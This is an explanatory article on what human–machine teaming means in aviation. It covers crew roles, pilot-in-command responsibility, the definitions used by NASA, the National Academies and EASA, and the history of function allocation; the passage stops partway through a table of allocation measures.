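# Human–machine teaming in aviation: what the term should and should not mean

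## Who does what in aviation today, and who answers for the flight?

Human–machine teaming in aviation means people and machines working interdependently, towards a shared goal, to fly aircraft or direct air traffic. They work interdependently when the work of one depends on what the other does, or goes better because of it. NASA researchers and the European Union's aviation regulator use the term. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), advises the industry against using it in its *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025).

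Aviation had teams before anyone applied the word to machines. Several people, in the aircraft and on the ground, share the work of every airline flight, and one of them is legally responsible for the flight.

### One flight, from planning to landing

Before a scheduled flight from Boston to Denver, a dispatcher, an airline employee in an operations centre, plans the route and the fuel. The dispatcher and the captain are jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing the flight, as AirlineGeeks' *Airline Dispatchers* (2025) explains. ICAO's *Rules of the Air* (2024), the standards of the United Nations agency for civil aviation, also requires the captain, as pilot in command, to study the weather reports and forecasts, the fuel needed and an alternative in case the flight cannot go as planned before the flight begins. Once the aircraft has left, the dispatcher follows its progress,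 passes on any safety information, and must cancel or replan the flight if he or she believes it cannot safely continue.

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by issuing clearances, which are permissions to proceed to a given point under given conditions, usually a route and an altitude. A controller handles many aircraft at once and sends every instruction by radio or data link to a pilot, who carries it out.

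Machines carry out much of the flying. The pilots load the route into the flight management system, a computer with a large navigation database, and it works out the path. The autopilot moves the control surfaces to follow that path, or to hold a heading or altitude that a pilot has selected, while the autothrottle sets engine power. Each of these systems has several modes, and the flight mode annunciator, a strip on the pilots' main display, shows which ones are in use. The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) describes this strip as the pilots' source for "who is doing what".

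Suppose the Denver controller clears the flight to descend to 10,000 feet. One pilot acknowledges by radio. The other dials in the new altitude and selects a descent mode. The autothrottle reduces power, the autopilot lowers the nose, and both pilots check the annunciator to confirm that the intended mode is active. Three people and two machines have each done part of one task in well under a minute.

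Machines have done parts of the flying for more than a century. The National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014) traces the practice to the Sperry autopilot of 1912, which held an aircraft straight and level. At a Paris air show two years later, an aircraft fitted with one flew past steadily with both its pilots standing on the wings. By 1947 a transport aircraft had crossed the Atlantic under autopilot from take-off to landing. The Airbus A320 of 1987 put digital computers between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces, and their software stops the pilot's commands from taking the aircraft outside its safe range. The people involved in these developments do not seem to have needed the word "team" to describe them.

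### Flying, monitoring and working as a crew

In an airline crew, captain and first officer are ranks, while "pilot flying" and "pilot monitoring" are roles that the two pilots can swap. A captain may spend a whole flight monitoring while the first officer flies, but on an ordinary flight the captain remains pilot in command throughout.

The FAA wants airlines to define the roles so that at every moment exactly one pilot is flying and one is monitoring. To hand over a role, one pilot assigns it aloud and the other accepts it aloud, with a short briefing on the state of the aircraft. The pilot flying manages the path of the aircraft and avoids tasks that would distract from it. The pilot monitoring keeps track of the aircraft, its systems and the controller's instructions, calls out any deviation, and intervenes if necessary.

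The pilot monitoring follows a set procedure for intervening. On the approach to Denver, the aircraft drifts slightly above the correct descent path, and the pilot monitoring calls "1-dot high", the error shown on the instrument. The pilot flying should answer "correcting" and then correct the path. If two such calls in a row get no response and safety requires it, the pilot monitoring announces that he or she has control, becomes the pilot flying, abandons the landing and climbs away. The procedure covers both a colleague who has made a mistake and one who has become incapacitated without obvious signs.

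The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance for airlines on controlling an aircraft's path and energy, says the pilot flying is always controlling the aircraft, whether the automatic systems are on or off. It describes those systems as tools the pilot uses to do so. The pilot monitoring therefore watches both the pilot flying and the automatic systems that pilot is using.

The aviation industry was slow to recognize monitoring as a job. It used the term "pilot not flying" until the FAA backed "pilot monitoring" in 2003, arguing that it made more sense to describe pilots by what they do, according to ACT ARC, an advisory committee on airline training that the FAA set up. The committee also cites a long list of accidents and incidents in which US investigators found that inadequate monitoring had contributed, including Air France flight 447 and Asiana flight 214. Routine duties can also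 interfere with monitoring. The FAA describes an airline that required crews to make a passenger announcement on passing 10,000 feet, just when new altitude clearances and radio frequency changes were likely to arrive. During the announcement, the crew was in effect reduced to one pilot. The airline later dropped the requirement.

This arrangement depends on crew resource management, the trained practice by which crews communicate, share work and check each other. It began as cockpit resource management, which applied team management ideas to the flight deck. The FAA (1993) explained that "crew" replaced "cockpit" as the programmes grew to include cabin crews, maintenance staff and others. The Trinidad and Tobago Civil Aviation Authority's *Crew Resource Management Training* (2023), which follows FAA guidance, lists the topics covered as situation awareness (knowing what the aircraft and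 its surroundings are doing), communication, teamwork, task allocation and decision making. US airlines must give the training to pilots and flight attendants, and must give dispatchers a separate counterpart, according to the FAA's *Crew Resource Management Training* (2004).

In a talk reported by Aerospace America (2026), Amy Pritchett, who heads the aerospace engineering department at Penn State University, gave the example of one pilot telling another that he will slow to manoeuvring speed if they hit turbulence. The second pilot then knows the plan before any control has moved, can object to it, and will notice if they hit turbulence and the speed doesn't change. An ordinary autopilot displays its current mode but does not provide this kind of advance notice.

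Crew resource management is officially defined as the effective use of all available resources, and the FAA lists people alongside hardware and information as resources. This definition is little help in deciding whether a machine could belong to a crew, because under it both the autopilot and the first officer are resources for the crew to use well. The habits of crew resource management are a better guide, because offering a role, accepting it, challenging a colleague and explaining a plan all need someone who can reply.

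### The pilot in command

In the United States, section 91.3 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 91.3) makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and "the final authority" on that operation. In an in-flight emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot in command may break any of the general flight rules in Part 91 as far as the emergency requires. The FAA may afterwards ask for a written report.

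Section 91.3 makes no exception for automation. The corresponding ICAO standard is more explicit, making the pilot in command responsible for operating the aircraft by the rules of the air "whether manipulating the controls or not". That phrase covers a captain whether the first officer or the autopilot is flying. A second clause gives the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft while in command. Pritchett reads section 91.3 as binding a remote pilot too, regardless of how much automation is in use.

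The FAA advises airlines that pilots remain responsible for the aircraft's path at all times. The agency warns that company policies written only about using the automation can end up shifting that responsibility onto the machine. This guidance is not legally binding, but it is hard to see how an airline could tell its captains anything else while section 91.3 is in force.

*Authority* here means being assigned and permitted to carry out a task, and *responsibility* means being accountable for the outcome to an organisation, a regulator or a court. An autopilot holding 35,000 feet has authority over the aircraft's altitude but no responsibility for it. The "final authority" in section 91.3, by contrast, is the right to make the final decision, which stays with the pilot even when the machine is doing the task. An *agent* is any person or machine that performs tasks in the operation. Calling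 the autopilot an agent implies nothing about whether it has intentions or should count as a crew member.

Pritchett argued that a person can delegate authority to a machine and take it back, but cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome.

Captains have long answered for work that other people do. Under the airline rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the pilot in command has full control over the other crew members and their duties in flight, even duties that he or she holds no certificate to perform. A person can therefore already be legally responsible for a task without being qualified to do it. Crew members are only partly comparable to machines, however. A first officer, unlike an autopilot, is a licensed professional who also answers for his or her own conduct and can lose the licence.

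Manufacturers, airlines and dispatchers have duties as well as the pilot in command. Under the FAA's 2025 framework, the manufacturer is responsible for designing and building systems that perform their intended function, the airline for supporting the pilot before and during the flight, and the pilot for conducting the particular flight safely with the aircraft and conditions at hand. Dispatchers have the legal duties already described. When something happens that neither the manufacturer nor the airline foresaw, the pilot must manage it "with the capabilities available".

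### Machines that do more of the task

*Increasingly autonomous system* is the usual term for machines in the wide range between an autopilot that holds an altitude and a machine that chooses one. Such a system carries out more and more of a task, including decisions, without continuous human direction. The term comes from a 2014 National Research Council report that NASA requested. Lauber, who co-chaired the study, told a congressional committee that the group had coined the term (*Testimony of John K. Lauber*, 2015).

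The committee wanted a word for a range of systems. At one end are today's automatic systems, such as autopilots, and drones that a person flies remotely. At the other end is an aircraft that needs no pilot and deals with controllers and other traffic as a piloted aircraft would, or a traffic system that needs no controllers. Most of the report concerns the systems in between. A system moves along the range as it handles more complex tasks, for longer, with substantially less human intervention.

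To say what such a system does, the committee borrowed a four-step cycle from the theory of air combat: observe, orient, decide, act. An autonomous system takes in information, interprets it against the task, picks an action and carries it out, then looks at the result and starts again. This turns out to be a weak test of autonomy taken alone, since by the committee's own account a digital flight control system may run the cycle thirty times a second merely to keep an aircraft steady. A comparison of advanced automation with advanced autonomy does more to separate them:

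| Characteristic | Advanced automation | Advanced autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Gives varying responses when the same input recurs | Sometimes | Usually |
| Copes with events outside normal operations | Rarely | Usually |
| Takes decisions in place of a person | Rarely | Potentially |
| Behaves as experience, rather than design, has shaped it | Never | Usually |

These entries are a committee's judgement, and the committee conceded that no single characteristic makes a system automatic or autonomous. Still, the first and last rows matter for anyone who works with such a system on a flight deck. A pilot can learn the modes of a conventional autopilot and predict what it will do next, but prediction is harder when a system may respond differently to the same situation tomorrow.

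The committee also disagreed with ICAO's 2011 definition of an autonomous aircraft as an unmanned aircraft that does not allow a pilot to intervene in managing the flight. It proposed changing "allow" to "require", because operators of unmanned aircraft can normally intervene whenever they are in contact with them. Under the committee's definition, a person may remain available, and possibly answerable, without having anything to do. The committee thought that people would matter more as systems became more autonomous, because someone has to make sure that the systems are properly designed, tested, deployed and monitored.

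### Operations that change the crew

Several kinds of operation now make the arrangement that the Denver flight illustrates harder to keep. The most discussed involve eVTOL aircraft, electric machines that take off and land vertically and are meant mainly for short trips over cities. In 2025, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues reported in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* that every eVTOL concept then proposed used an indirect flight control system. The pilot uses hand controls to request, for example, a rate of climb, and software works out what the rotors and control surfaces must do to achieve it. The aircraft are designed for one pilot or none.

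Earlier studies had found eVTOL aircraft hard to control while slowing from wing-borne flight to a hover, so engineers proposed an automatic hover mode. It could engage by itself below a certain ground speed, slow the aircraft at a set rate, or bring it to a stop at a chosen point. The choice matters because, as Neogi and colleagues note, some of these options may reduce the pilot's understanding of what is happening and require frequent checks of the displays.

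A single pilot with advanced automation may well have advantages over one without it, but still lacks a second pilot and the crew resource management that comes with one. Airliners would lose the same things under reduced-crew operations, in which one pilot instead of two is at the controls for part or all of a flight. Under the two-pilot procedure, a pilot who gets no response to two challenges takes over from the other. With one pilot at the controls, only a machine could do this on the flight deck.

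Remotely piloted aircraft have already lost much of the traditional cockpit. The National Research Council recounts that delays in satellite links kept distant operators from hand-flying large military drones, so the aircraft followed pre-set points on their own. It also notes that the first ground station for the Global Hawk drone, in 1998, had no stick or rudder pedals. Civil operators now want to go further, with what the FAA describes as "one pilot to many" operations, in which a group of people manages a larger group of aircraft. Neogi and colleagues think that overseeing several fast, heavy aircraft would differ from the work of both pilots and dispatchers and would raise different safety concerns.

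Controllers face a similar change. Software could take over parts of a controller's job, such as finding a route clear of other traffic, and leave the controller to supervise the rest. That would be a smaller change than the National Research Council's traffic system, which has no controllers.

Existing rules for approving aircraft assume that the aircraft is a tool and that the pilots using it are responsible for its safe operation. A new machine that takes over part of the work of a pilot, controller or dispatcher raises the question of whether it is a better tool or a member of the crew. If it is a tool, designers need to make it clear and predictable, and pilots need to learn to use and monitor it. If it is a crew member, pilots could reasonably expect from it some of what they expect from each other: a warning before it acts, a response when they challenge it, and an alert when it cannot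 handle the situation.

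## What do people mean when they call a human and a machine a team?

Writers on human–machine teaming use the word "team" in at least four senses. In the loosest sense, anyone who works with automation is on a team with it. In a narrower sense, a person and a machine are a team when they work interdependently towards a common goal. Some writers use the word only when the machine is independent enough to fill a role on the team, and some only when people treat the machine as a social partner. A system can be a team member in one sense and clearly not in another, and writers often switch between senses without saying so.

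### Automation and interdependence

The loosest sense appears mostly in writing for a general audience. Aerospace America says human–machine teaming "is already part of your life" if your phone suggests your next words or your car gives a physical warning when it leaves its lane. By that standard, the crew on the way to Denver were teamed with the autopilot, the autothrottle and the flight management system, and the pilots standing on the wings in Paris were teamed with Sperry's invention. This usage is fine, but it doesn't distinguish one piece of automation from another, and a regulator could not base a rule on it.

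NASA's researchers want a narrower meaning. *Challenges, Research, and Opportunities for Human–Machine Teaming in Aviation*, a NASA memorandum by Graydon, Holbrook and colleagues (2025), examines what teaming means as part of a proposed research agenda. In a conference paper on eVTOL aircraft, the same five researchers (Neogi and colleagues) define a human–machine team as at least one person and at least one machine "working in tandem interdependently to achieve a collective goal". The machine only has to be non-organic and run on an algorithm, so it is mainly the word "interdependently" that narrows the definition.

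They distinguish interdependence in activity from interdependence in outcome. Activities are interdependent when one agent needs another's task done to do its own. On the descent into Denver, the autopilot could not start down until a pilot had selected an altitude, and the pilots could not confirm the descent until the autopilot had begun it. Outcomes are interdependent to the extent that the team's result has consequences for each member. Outcome interdependence is harder to apply to a machine because an autopilot, unlike a first officer, has no stake in the landing in any ordinary sense.

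Neogi and colleagues also expect each agent to use its particular abilities and information to help the other, so that the work goes better with both or requires both. Dividing the tasks sensibly is not enough, because two agents can each do their share without helping each other.

The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) borrows a slightly stricter definition from Cuevas and colleagues (2007). A human–AI team consists of people and AI systems "requiring collaboration and coordination to achieve successful task completion". A machine that only improves the work would satisfy NASA's wording but arguably not this one, since the people could complete the task without it.

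The same glossary's general definition of a team, from a 1992 work by Salas and colleagues, begins with "two or more people" who have assigned roles and interact adaptively towards a common goal. Read literally, this excludes a lone pilot working with a computer. Yet the entry for "teammate" allows for animals, birds, robots and software agents. The committee evidently meant to include machines, but did not specify in the glossary which features of a human team a human–machine team must have.

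### Independence and social partnership

Some authors count a machine as a team member only when it can do its part without someone directing it. Neogi and colleagues write that a machine "teammate" must perform its roles with some operational independence. They use "autonomy" to mean the freedom to act and decide independently of others, and the ability to scan and analyse the surroundings, make decisions in line with an assigned goal and learn from the results. The abstract of *Training Challenges in Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* similarly describes support tools evolving into "adaptive, autonomous teammates".

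The National Academies distinguish autonomy from automation much as the National Research Council did. They call a system autonomous if it can respond to situations that nobody anticipated or programmed it to handle. An autopilot that holds 35,000 feet is therefore automation, however reliable it is.

Defining a machine teammate by its autonomy risks circularity. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, approvingly quote a definition of autonomy as technology that can work with people as a teammate, performing a human teammate's essential functions. If a teammate is a machine with autonomy, and autonomy is the capacity to be a teammate, an engineer cannot learn from either term what to build. The definition becomes usable only through the two features Lyons and colleagues draw from it, because an observer can check whether a machine takes on a role within the team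 and communicates with the other members.

Lyons and colleagues, of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University, are more interested in how people experience the machine. They compare an advanced autopilot with a wingman, the pilot who flies alongside and protects another in combat. A pilot sets a heading on the autopilot much as a passenger picks a floor in a lift. The same pilot, they write, would probably recoil from a dangerous mission in which an autonomous drone replaced a trusted wingman. The autopilot and the drone both make sophisticated decisions on which the pilot's life depends. But the pilot can easily verify what the autopilot does, and has to believe that a wingman will help when it matters.

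Their explanation is that close cooperation with the wingman draws on social habits that humans evolved through group foraging and warfare, while using an autopilot does not. This hypothesis is plausible, and they cite evolutionary and brain research to support it, but the recoiling pilot is a thought experiment rather than a finding. One experiment they cite suggests that the social element may matter less when people can see the reasons for a machine's recommendations. Participants were twice as likely to comply with software that proposed re-routing a drone when they could see its reasons. Without the reasons, compliance was correlated with trust in the software, but this correlation disappeared when the reasons were shown.

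Lyons and colleagues say that because machines are deterministic, the difference between automation and autonomy "lies in the eye of the human beholder". Oddly, this means the same equipment could be a tool to a captain who has flown with it for ten years and a teammate to a first officer who started using it last week. It could also stop being a teammate as people get used to it.

Independence and social standing do not have to go together. Lyons and colleagues give the example of Paro, a companion robot shaped like a baby seal, which might draw strong social responses from people while having no autonomy. A warehouse cart might choose its own goals, plan where to put the stock and steer around the staff without anyone feeling that they had a relationship with it. An aircraft system with a pleasant voice could, like Paro, draw social responses while having little autonomy.

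### Teammates that do not exist yet

Neogi and colleagues use three of these senses in less than a page. They define a team in terms of interdependence, then add independence when they describe a teammate. A few lines later they write that a machine can rise from tool to teammate when it "appears to possess" the ability to act independently, adapt and learn, because that appearance can engage people's social instincts. A designer could create that appearance without giving the machine any real independence.

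The paper's use of the term is harder to reconcile with a claim it takes from the National Academies, that teammates need a level of autonomy that "exceeds current systems". If so, no machine now in service is a teammate. Yet the paper uses the language of human–machine teaming for a pilot using an automatic hover mode, which requires much less autonomy.

Several European researchers use "human–machine teaming" as the name of a research goal that has not yet been reached. *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teams in Aviation*, from the European HAIKU project, describes the AI that aviation has adopted so far as "just more automation", with the pilot or controller still very much in command. It places partnership in the future, with assistants that decide what to do, negotiate with the crew and even reconsider their goals. Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and Pape similarly conclude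 that current levels of automation are insufficient for effective teaming. Their paper, *Human-AI Teaming - The Challenges from a Practitioner's Perspective*, draws on a workshop with designers of digital assistants for aviation, where one question was whether a project needs teaming at all or could use AI as a mere tool.

The other option is to say that today's pilots and machines form teams, in the sense that they work interdependently, but that the machines are not teammates. This matches how NASA's researchers write. It fits poorly with the National Academies' glossary, which defines a teammate as "a fellow member of a team", but it at least keeps the claims modest. A researcher who puts a pilot in a simulator with present-day automation and calls the pair a team is then claiming that their work is interdependent. Calling the same equipment a teammate is a much stronger claim, and a manufacturer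 that makes it should have to show what the machine does when something happens that its designers did not foresee.

The claim about current systems may become outdated, because AI has advanced quickly since the National Academies published their report in 2022. The claim is strongest for equipment that regulators have approved for cockpits and control rooms, which adopt new technology late. Even there, whether it holds depends on how much independence a role requires, which the phrase "some degree of operational independence" doesn't specify.

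### The European classes

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest in turning "teaming" into a category. Its March 2024 concept paper, Issue 02, sorts AI systems into levels by what the machine does and how much authority the "end user", such as a pilot or controller, keeps. EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval, which is narrower than permission to carry out a task.

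| EASA level | What the machine does | End user's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Helps gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B, human assistance | Helps the user choose between options | Full |
| 2A, cooperation | Carries out actions, and takes some decisions, under the user's direction | Full |
| 2B, collaboration | Decides and acts under the user's supervision | Partial |
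| 3A, safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts, with a person able to override it when alerted | Limited |
| 3B, non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts with no user involved | None, as there is no user |

Issue 02 uses "human-AI teaming" for all of Level 2, where the machine can select and perform actions by itself, while the end user can override any of them and remains accountable for the operation. The person makes every decision below Level 2, and the machine has full authority to make and carry out decisions above it.

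EASA uses "cooperation" and "collaboration" for quite different arrangements, although the words are near-synonyms in ordinary English. In cooperation, the machine helps the user achieve the user's own goal. Designers fix in advance who does what at each stage, and the machine reports back on what it has done. The user and the machine don't need a shared picture of the situation, and communication is not essential. One of EASA's examples is an assistant that configures the aircraft for the approach after the pilot has decided to land.

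In collaboration, the user and the machine pursue a shared goal and can change who does what during the flight. EASA describes a descent in which the machine manages speed, using the throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot handles attitude and trim. Tasks can move between the two, but only one may hold a task at a time, so the pilot leaves the throttles alone. EASA's fullest example is a virtual co-pilot for reduced-crew operations, which would discuss changes of plan with the human pilot in natural language. EASA says the two need shared situation awareness to collaborate, though it adds that it uses this term for ease of reading and that a machine has only a "situation representation".

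Cooperation therefore fits poorly with NASA's definition, which requires a collective goal. EASA may also be reconsidering whether cooperation counts as teaming. In Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, released in June 2026, EASA (2026) leaves "teaming" out of the Level 2 heading, which reads "human-AI cooperation and collaboration". According to a blog summary, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the new text uses "human-AI teaming" only for Level 2B. That would bring EASA closer to NASA, but the draft could still change.

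The rules are unfinished. EASA published its first proposed AI regulations, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to EASA's (2026) paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. The proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act and, in EASA's words, prepares for "AI-based assistance and AI-human teaming" (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025). It sets general standards for Levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to fit those standards to particular parts of aviation.

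Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet responded to them and that the second proposal was still to come. Separately, EASA took comments until 12 August 2026 on proposed Issue 03, which adds guidance on advanced automation and more kinds of AI. A concept paper shows applicants what EASA is likely to expect but does not bind them.

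Issue 02 also limits the classes to systems that contain at least one machine-learning model, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data. The model must be "frozen" when EASA approves it, so it cannot continue training itself in service. That seems to rule out learning from what happens, which is part of what Neogi and colleagues expect of a teammate, although a frozen model could still use what a pilot had told it earlier in the flight. An EASA collaborator, the highest class to which the agency has applied the word "teaming", might therefore fall short of being a teammate in NASA's sense.

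### Four systems, sorted

The table shows these differences by applying the four senses and EASA's levels to a conventional autopilot, an assistant that ranks airports for a diversion, a cockpit decision aid called FOR-DEC AI, and an uncrewed wingman. The entries are judgements, and several depend on design details.

| System | Any work with automation | Interdependent work, common goal | Independent enough for a role | Social partner | EASA level |
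|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional autopilot | Yes | Yes, read literally | No | No | None |
| Diversion assistant | Yes | Depends on design | No | Unlikely | 1B |
| FOR-DEC AI | Yes | Probably | No | Possible | 1B, as described |
| Uncrewed wingman | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it works as imagined | Yes, for Lyons and colleagues | 2B or 3A, by analogy |

The autopilot is an awkward case for NASA's definition. It runs on an algorithm, its work and the pilots' depend on each other, and both serve the goal of getting to Denver. Neogi and colleagues could exclude it by requiring a team member to hold the goal itself, or to adjust its work to help the others, but their short definition includes neither requirement. EASA avoids the problem by leaving conventional autopilots out of its scheme, since they contain no machine-learning model. A machine-learning autopilot that could land the aircraft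 would be at Level 2A, provided that the pilot could always overrule it and abandon the landing. Under Issue 02, it would be part of a team and the conventional autopilot would not, even though the pilot might notice no difference between them.

Suppose a passenger falls seriously ill over Nebraska. The diversion assistant compares weather, runways and fuel and offers the crew a ranked list of airports. If the crew simply read the list, they depend on the assistant but it hardly depends on them. If they tell it that the patient needs a cardiac unit and it ranks the airports again, the work becomes interdependent. In both cases EASA puts the system at Level 1B, which is assistance and not teaming, because the crew choose the airport and fly there.

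Researchers also disagree about whether using such a system counts as teaming. The HAIKU project included AI support for a crew diverting to another airport among its cases of human–AI teaming. Lyons and colleagues classify machines that support individuals in their own tasks as decision support. For them, teaming centers on machines that act as equal members or support the team as a whole. The diversion assistant probably doesn't qualify under the National Academies' wording either, because crews already divert successfully without one.

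FOR-DEC AI, a product of Kairós Aeroespacial, was one of ten finalists in a competition that EASA held in September 2026. According to Ryan, it helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty during a decision. This is closer than a ranked list to what a good first officer contributes, and a crew might come to treat the software as someone to talk a problem through with. The company does not claim that role for it. It says, "The pilot remains the decision-maker," and intends the software to make its reasoning traceable rather than to take operational decisions independently. That description puts it at Level 1B, assuming that it contains a machine-learning model. EASA's levels depend on who decides and acts, and conversation counts only from Level 2B upwards, so FOR-DEC AI would rank below an automatic landing system even though it takes part in the crew's deliberations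 and the landing system does not.

The uncrewed wingman comes closest to meeting everyone's definition of a teammate. It fills a role that a person would otherwise fill, the pilot depends on it, and Lyons and colleagues consider it the clearest case of a machine that prompts social cooperation. EASA regulates civil aviation, so its levels apply to a combat drone only by analogy. If the pilot could intervene in every decision, the drone would be a collaborator at Level 2B. But a pilot in combat has little attention to spare, and a drone that needed so much supervision would be a poor wingman. If it were independent enough that the pilot stepped in only when alerted, it would move to Level 3A, which EASA calls advanced automation. That change would make the drone a better teammate under definitions based on independence, but EASA's scheme would no longer count it as a teammate.

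## How does teaming differ from dividing up the tasks?

Dividing up the tasks, which designers call *function allocation*, means deciding which person or machine performs each one. Teaming also covers how people and machines then exchange information, check each other's work and hand tasks over, so the pilots of two aircraft with the same automated flying tasks could still have quite different jobs.

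### The 1951 list

The best-known guide to function allocation came out of air traffic control. In 1950 ten psychologists led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University, funded by the US Air Navigation Development Board, interviewed controllers and studied plans for future equipment. They published their conclusions in Fitts's *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951). The group saw possibilities ranging from a fully automatic traffic system with no human operators to one in which controllers still made the critical decisions, with help from better displays and computers. To choose sensibly, planners needed to know what people and machines were each good at, so the psychologists drew up a list.

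| People did better than the machines of 1951 at | The machines of 1951 did better than people at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Reacting fast, and applying large forces smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising | Holding information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a lot of information for years and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
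| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Judgement | |

Some entries rested on measurements. In one experiment, researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots in flight, then showed them either their instruments or the ground and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to start moving the controls when they saw the instruments and 1.35 seconds when they saw the ground. An autopilot would have responded much sooner. The psychologists admitted that other entries were little better than informed opinion.

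A designer using the list starts with the goal. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) describes engineering psychologists working backwards from the goal to the functions the system needs, then predicting whether people or automation would perform each one more reliably and economically. For the descent into Denver, someone or something must understand the controller's clearance, work out when to start down, hold the path and decide what to do about a storm ahead. The machine works out when to start down, which is calculation, and holds the path, which is fast and repetitive work. The pilots handle the storm, which calls for judgement, and the clearance, because understanding speech required a person in 1951. Airliner pilots and automation divide the work roughly this way today.

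In practice, tasks rarely divide so neatly between people and machines. According to HFES, people usually perform the functions assigned to them best when a machine helps, for example by sensing or displaying information. The pilots deciding about the storm will want weather radar, so the designer has to consider how pilots and radar work together.

The psychologists warned that nobody could foresee what later machines would do, and they wanted planners to consider cost, training and lost skills as well, rather than treat the list as a formula. A pilot who routinely used automatic landing equipment, for instance, might lose the ability to land by hand. They also found a problem that comparing abilities would not have revealed. Most control centres had arranged their new flight progress boards, which controllers used to keep track of aircraft, in a way that prevented an assistant from seeing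 what the controller was doing. The assistant could therefore give less help and learned little of the controller's job. The psychologists also wrote of making the "man-machine team" harmonious and effective, so people in this field were already talking about teams when the list appeared.

Later writers remembered the list better than the warnings. The list became known as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, noted that researchers were still citing it after sixty years, despite the many allocation methods proposed since.

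### What the list leaves out

The list is out of date. Computers now store and retrieve far more than any person can, and machine-learning systems find patterns and generalise from examples, which the psychologists counted as human strengths. A designer could fix this by updating the entries, but the more serious objections would apply even to an accurate list.

In *Allocation of Functions between Man and Machines in Automated Systems* (1963), Nehemiah Jordan argued against dividing tasks by comparing people with machines. Such a comparison requires describing both in the same terms, which in practice are engineering terms such as speed, accuracy and capacity. But once a human function is described that precisely, an engineer can in principle build a machine to perform it, and the person will lose the comparison. Jordan thought people and machines were complementary rather than comparable.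 He thought designers should ask how to combine them, because people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are consistent but inflexible.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) takes the criticism further, arguing that human engineering set out from the beginning to use training, design and automation to make people perform more reliably, like the machines it compared them to. This seems a little unfair to the 1951 group, because the criticism fits their list better than the rest of their report. The report's foreword endorses the principle that machines should be made for people, and passes on a reviewer's warning against relying only on a "machine" model of human behaviour.

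Jordan's alternative is attractive but gives designers little guidance. A designer who knows that a pilot and an automatic hover mode complement each other still has to decide which of them should slow the aircraft down.

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, objected to the assumption that a designer can substitute a machine for a person in one task and leave everything else unchanged. They argued that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so working out "who does what" cannot improve coordination between people and automation. They proposed asking instead, "How do we make them get along together?" Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had already warned that automating industrial processes might expand the problems with human operators rather than eliminate them.

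The flight management system relieved pilots of calculation but gave them programming to do. In a survey by Earl Wiener in the 1980s, more than half of the pilots of highly automated aircraft agreed that automation did not reduce their total workload. *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, a report for NASA by Eric Johnson and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, cites the survey and adds that the demands of the automation tend to rise during the arrival and approach, when pilots already have the most to do.

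These were pilots' opinions about the equipment of the time, and a defender of allocation can fairly reply that if programming the computer is a new task, the designer should add it to the list and allocate it. Dekker and Woods are right that the original comparison would never have revealed this task, because it exists only once a person and a machine share the work. That is a reason to extend the method, but it doesn't show that designers can do without one.

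Robert Fuld also criticized formal function allocation from his own experience of design. *The Future of Function Allocation* (1996) reports that he called it problematic and frustrating in 1993, while leading textbooks were still recommending it, and that hardly anyone had replied. *To automate or not to automate* (2023) similarly says that the scales researchers later developed for ranking degrees of automation mostly described the possibilities, without explaining how or why to give a particular task to a person or a machine, and so interest moved to teaming.

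### Taskwork and teamwork

*Taskwork* is the work an operation needs no matter who does it, such as setting an aircraft's speed. *Teamwork* is the extra work of coordinating, informing and checking that arises because the tasks are split between agents. For example, a pilot flying entirely by hand has to slow the aircraft, while a pilot using an autothrottle has to set the target speed, confirm that the autothrottle has accepted it and check that the aircraft slows.

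The amount of teamwork depends on how the designer divides the tasks. Suppose the pilot controls the aircraft's pitch and the autothrottle controls its speed. Lowering the nose makes the aircraft accelerate, so every adjustment by one agent makes work for the other. An allocation that looks tidy on a chart may assign such closely linked tasks to different agents.

In *Requirements for effective function allocation* (2014), Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett specify that each agent must be able to perform every function it is given. The Fitts list covers little more than this. Each agent must also be able to perform all its functions together, including the teamwork. A pilot can answer the radio, look for traffic and extend the speed brakes, but perhaps not all within the same ten seconds. A machine that flies perfectly but cannot let the pilot know what it is about to do would also fail this requirement.

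The allocation should also require only a reasonable amount of teamwork and suit the way the work unfolds over time. That fit can be hard to judge from a diagram, and some problems appear only in a detailed simulation or in actual operations. Feigh and Pritchett also want designers to allocate functions deliberately, before anyone has created the technology and interfaces, so that the pilot isn't simply left with whatever the machine can't do.

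Both had earlier contributed to the Georgia Tech report, which covers work from 2006 to 2010 and turns the known problems with function allocation into eight measures. One counts mismatches between authority and responsibility. The others look for the following:

| Measure | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| Workload | How many actions the pilot has to perform, and how long they take |
| Coherence | Whether each agent's functions belong together |
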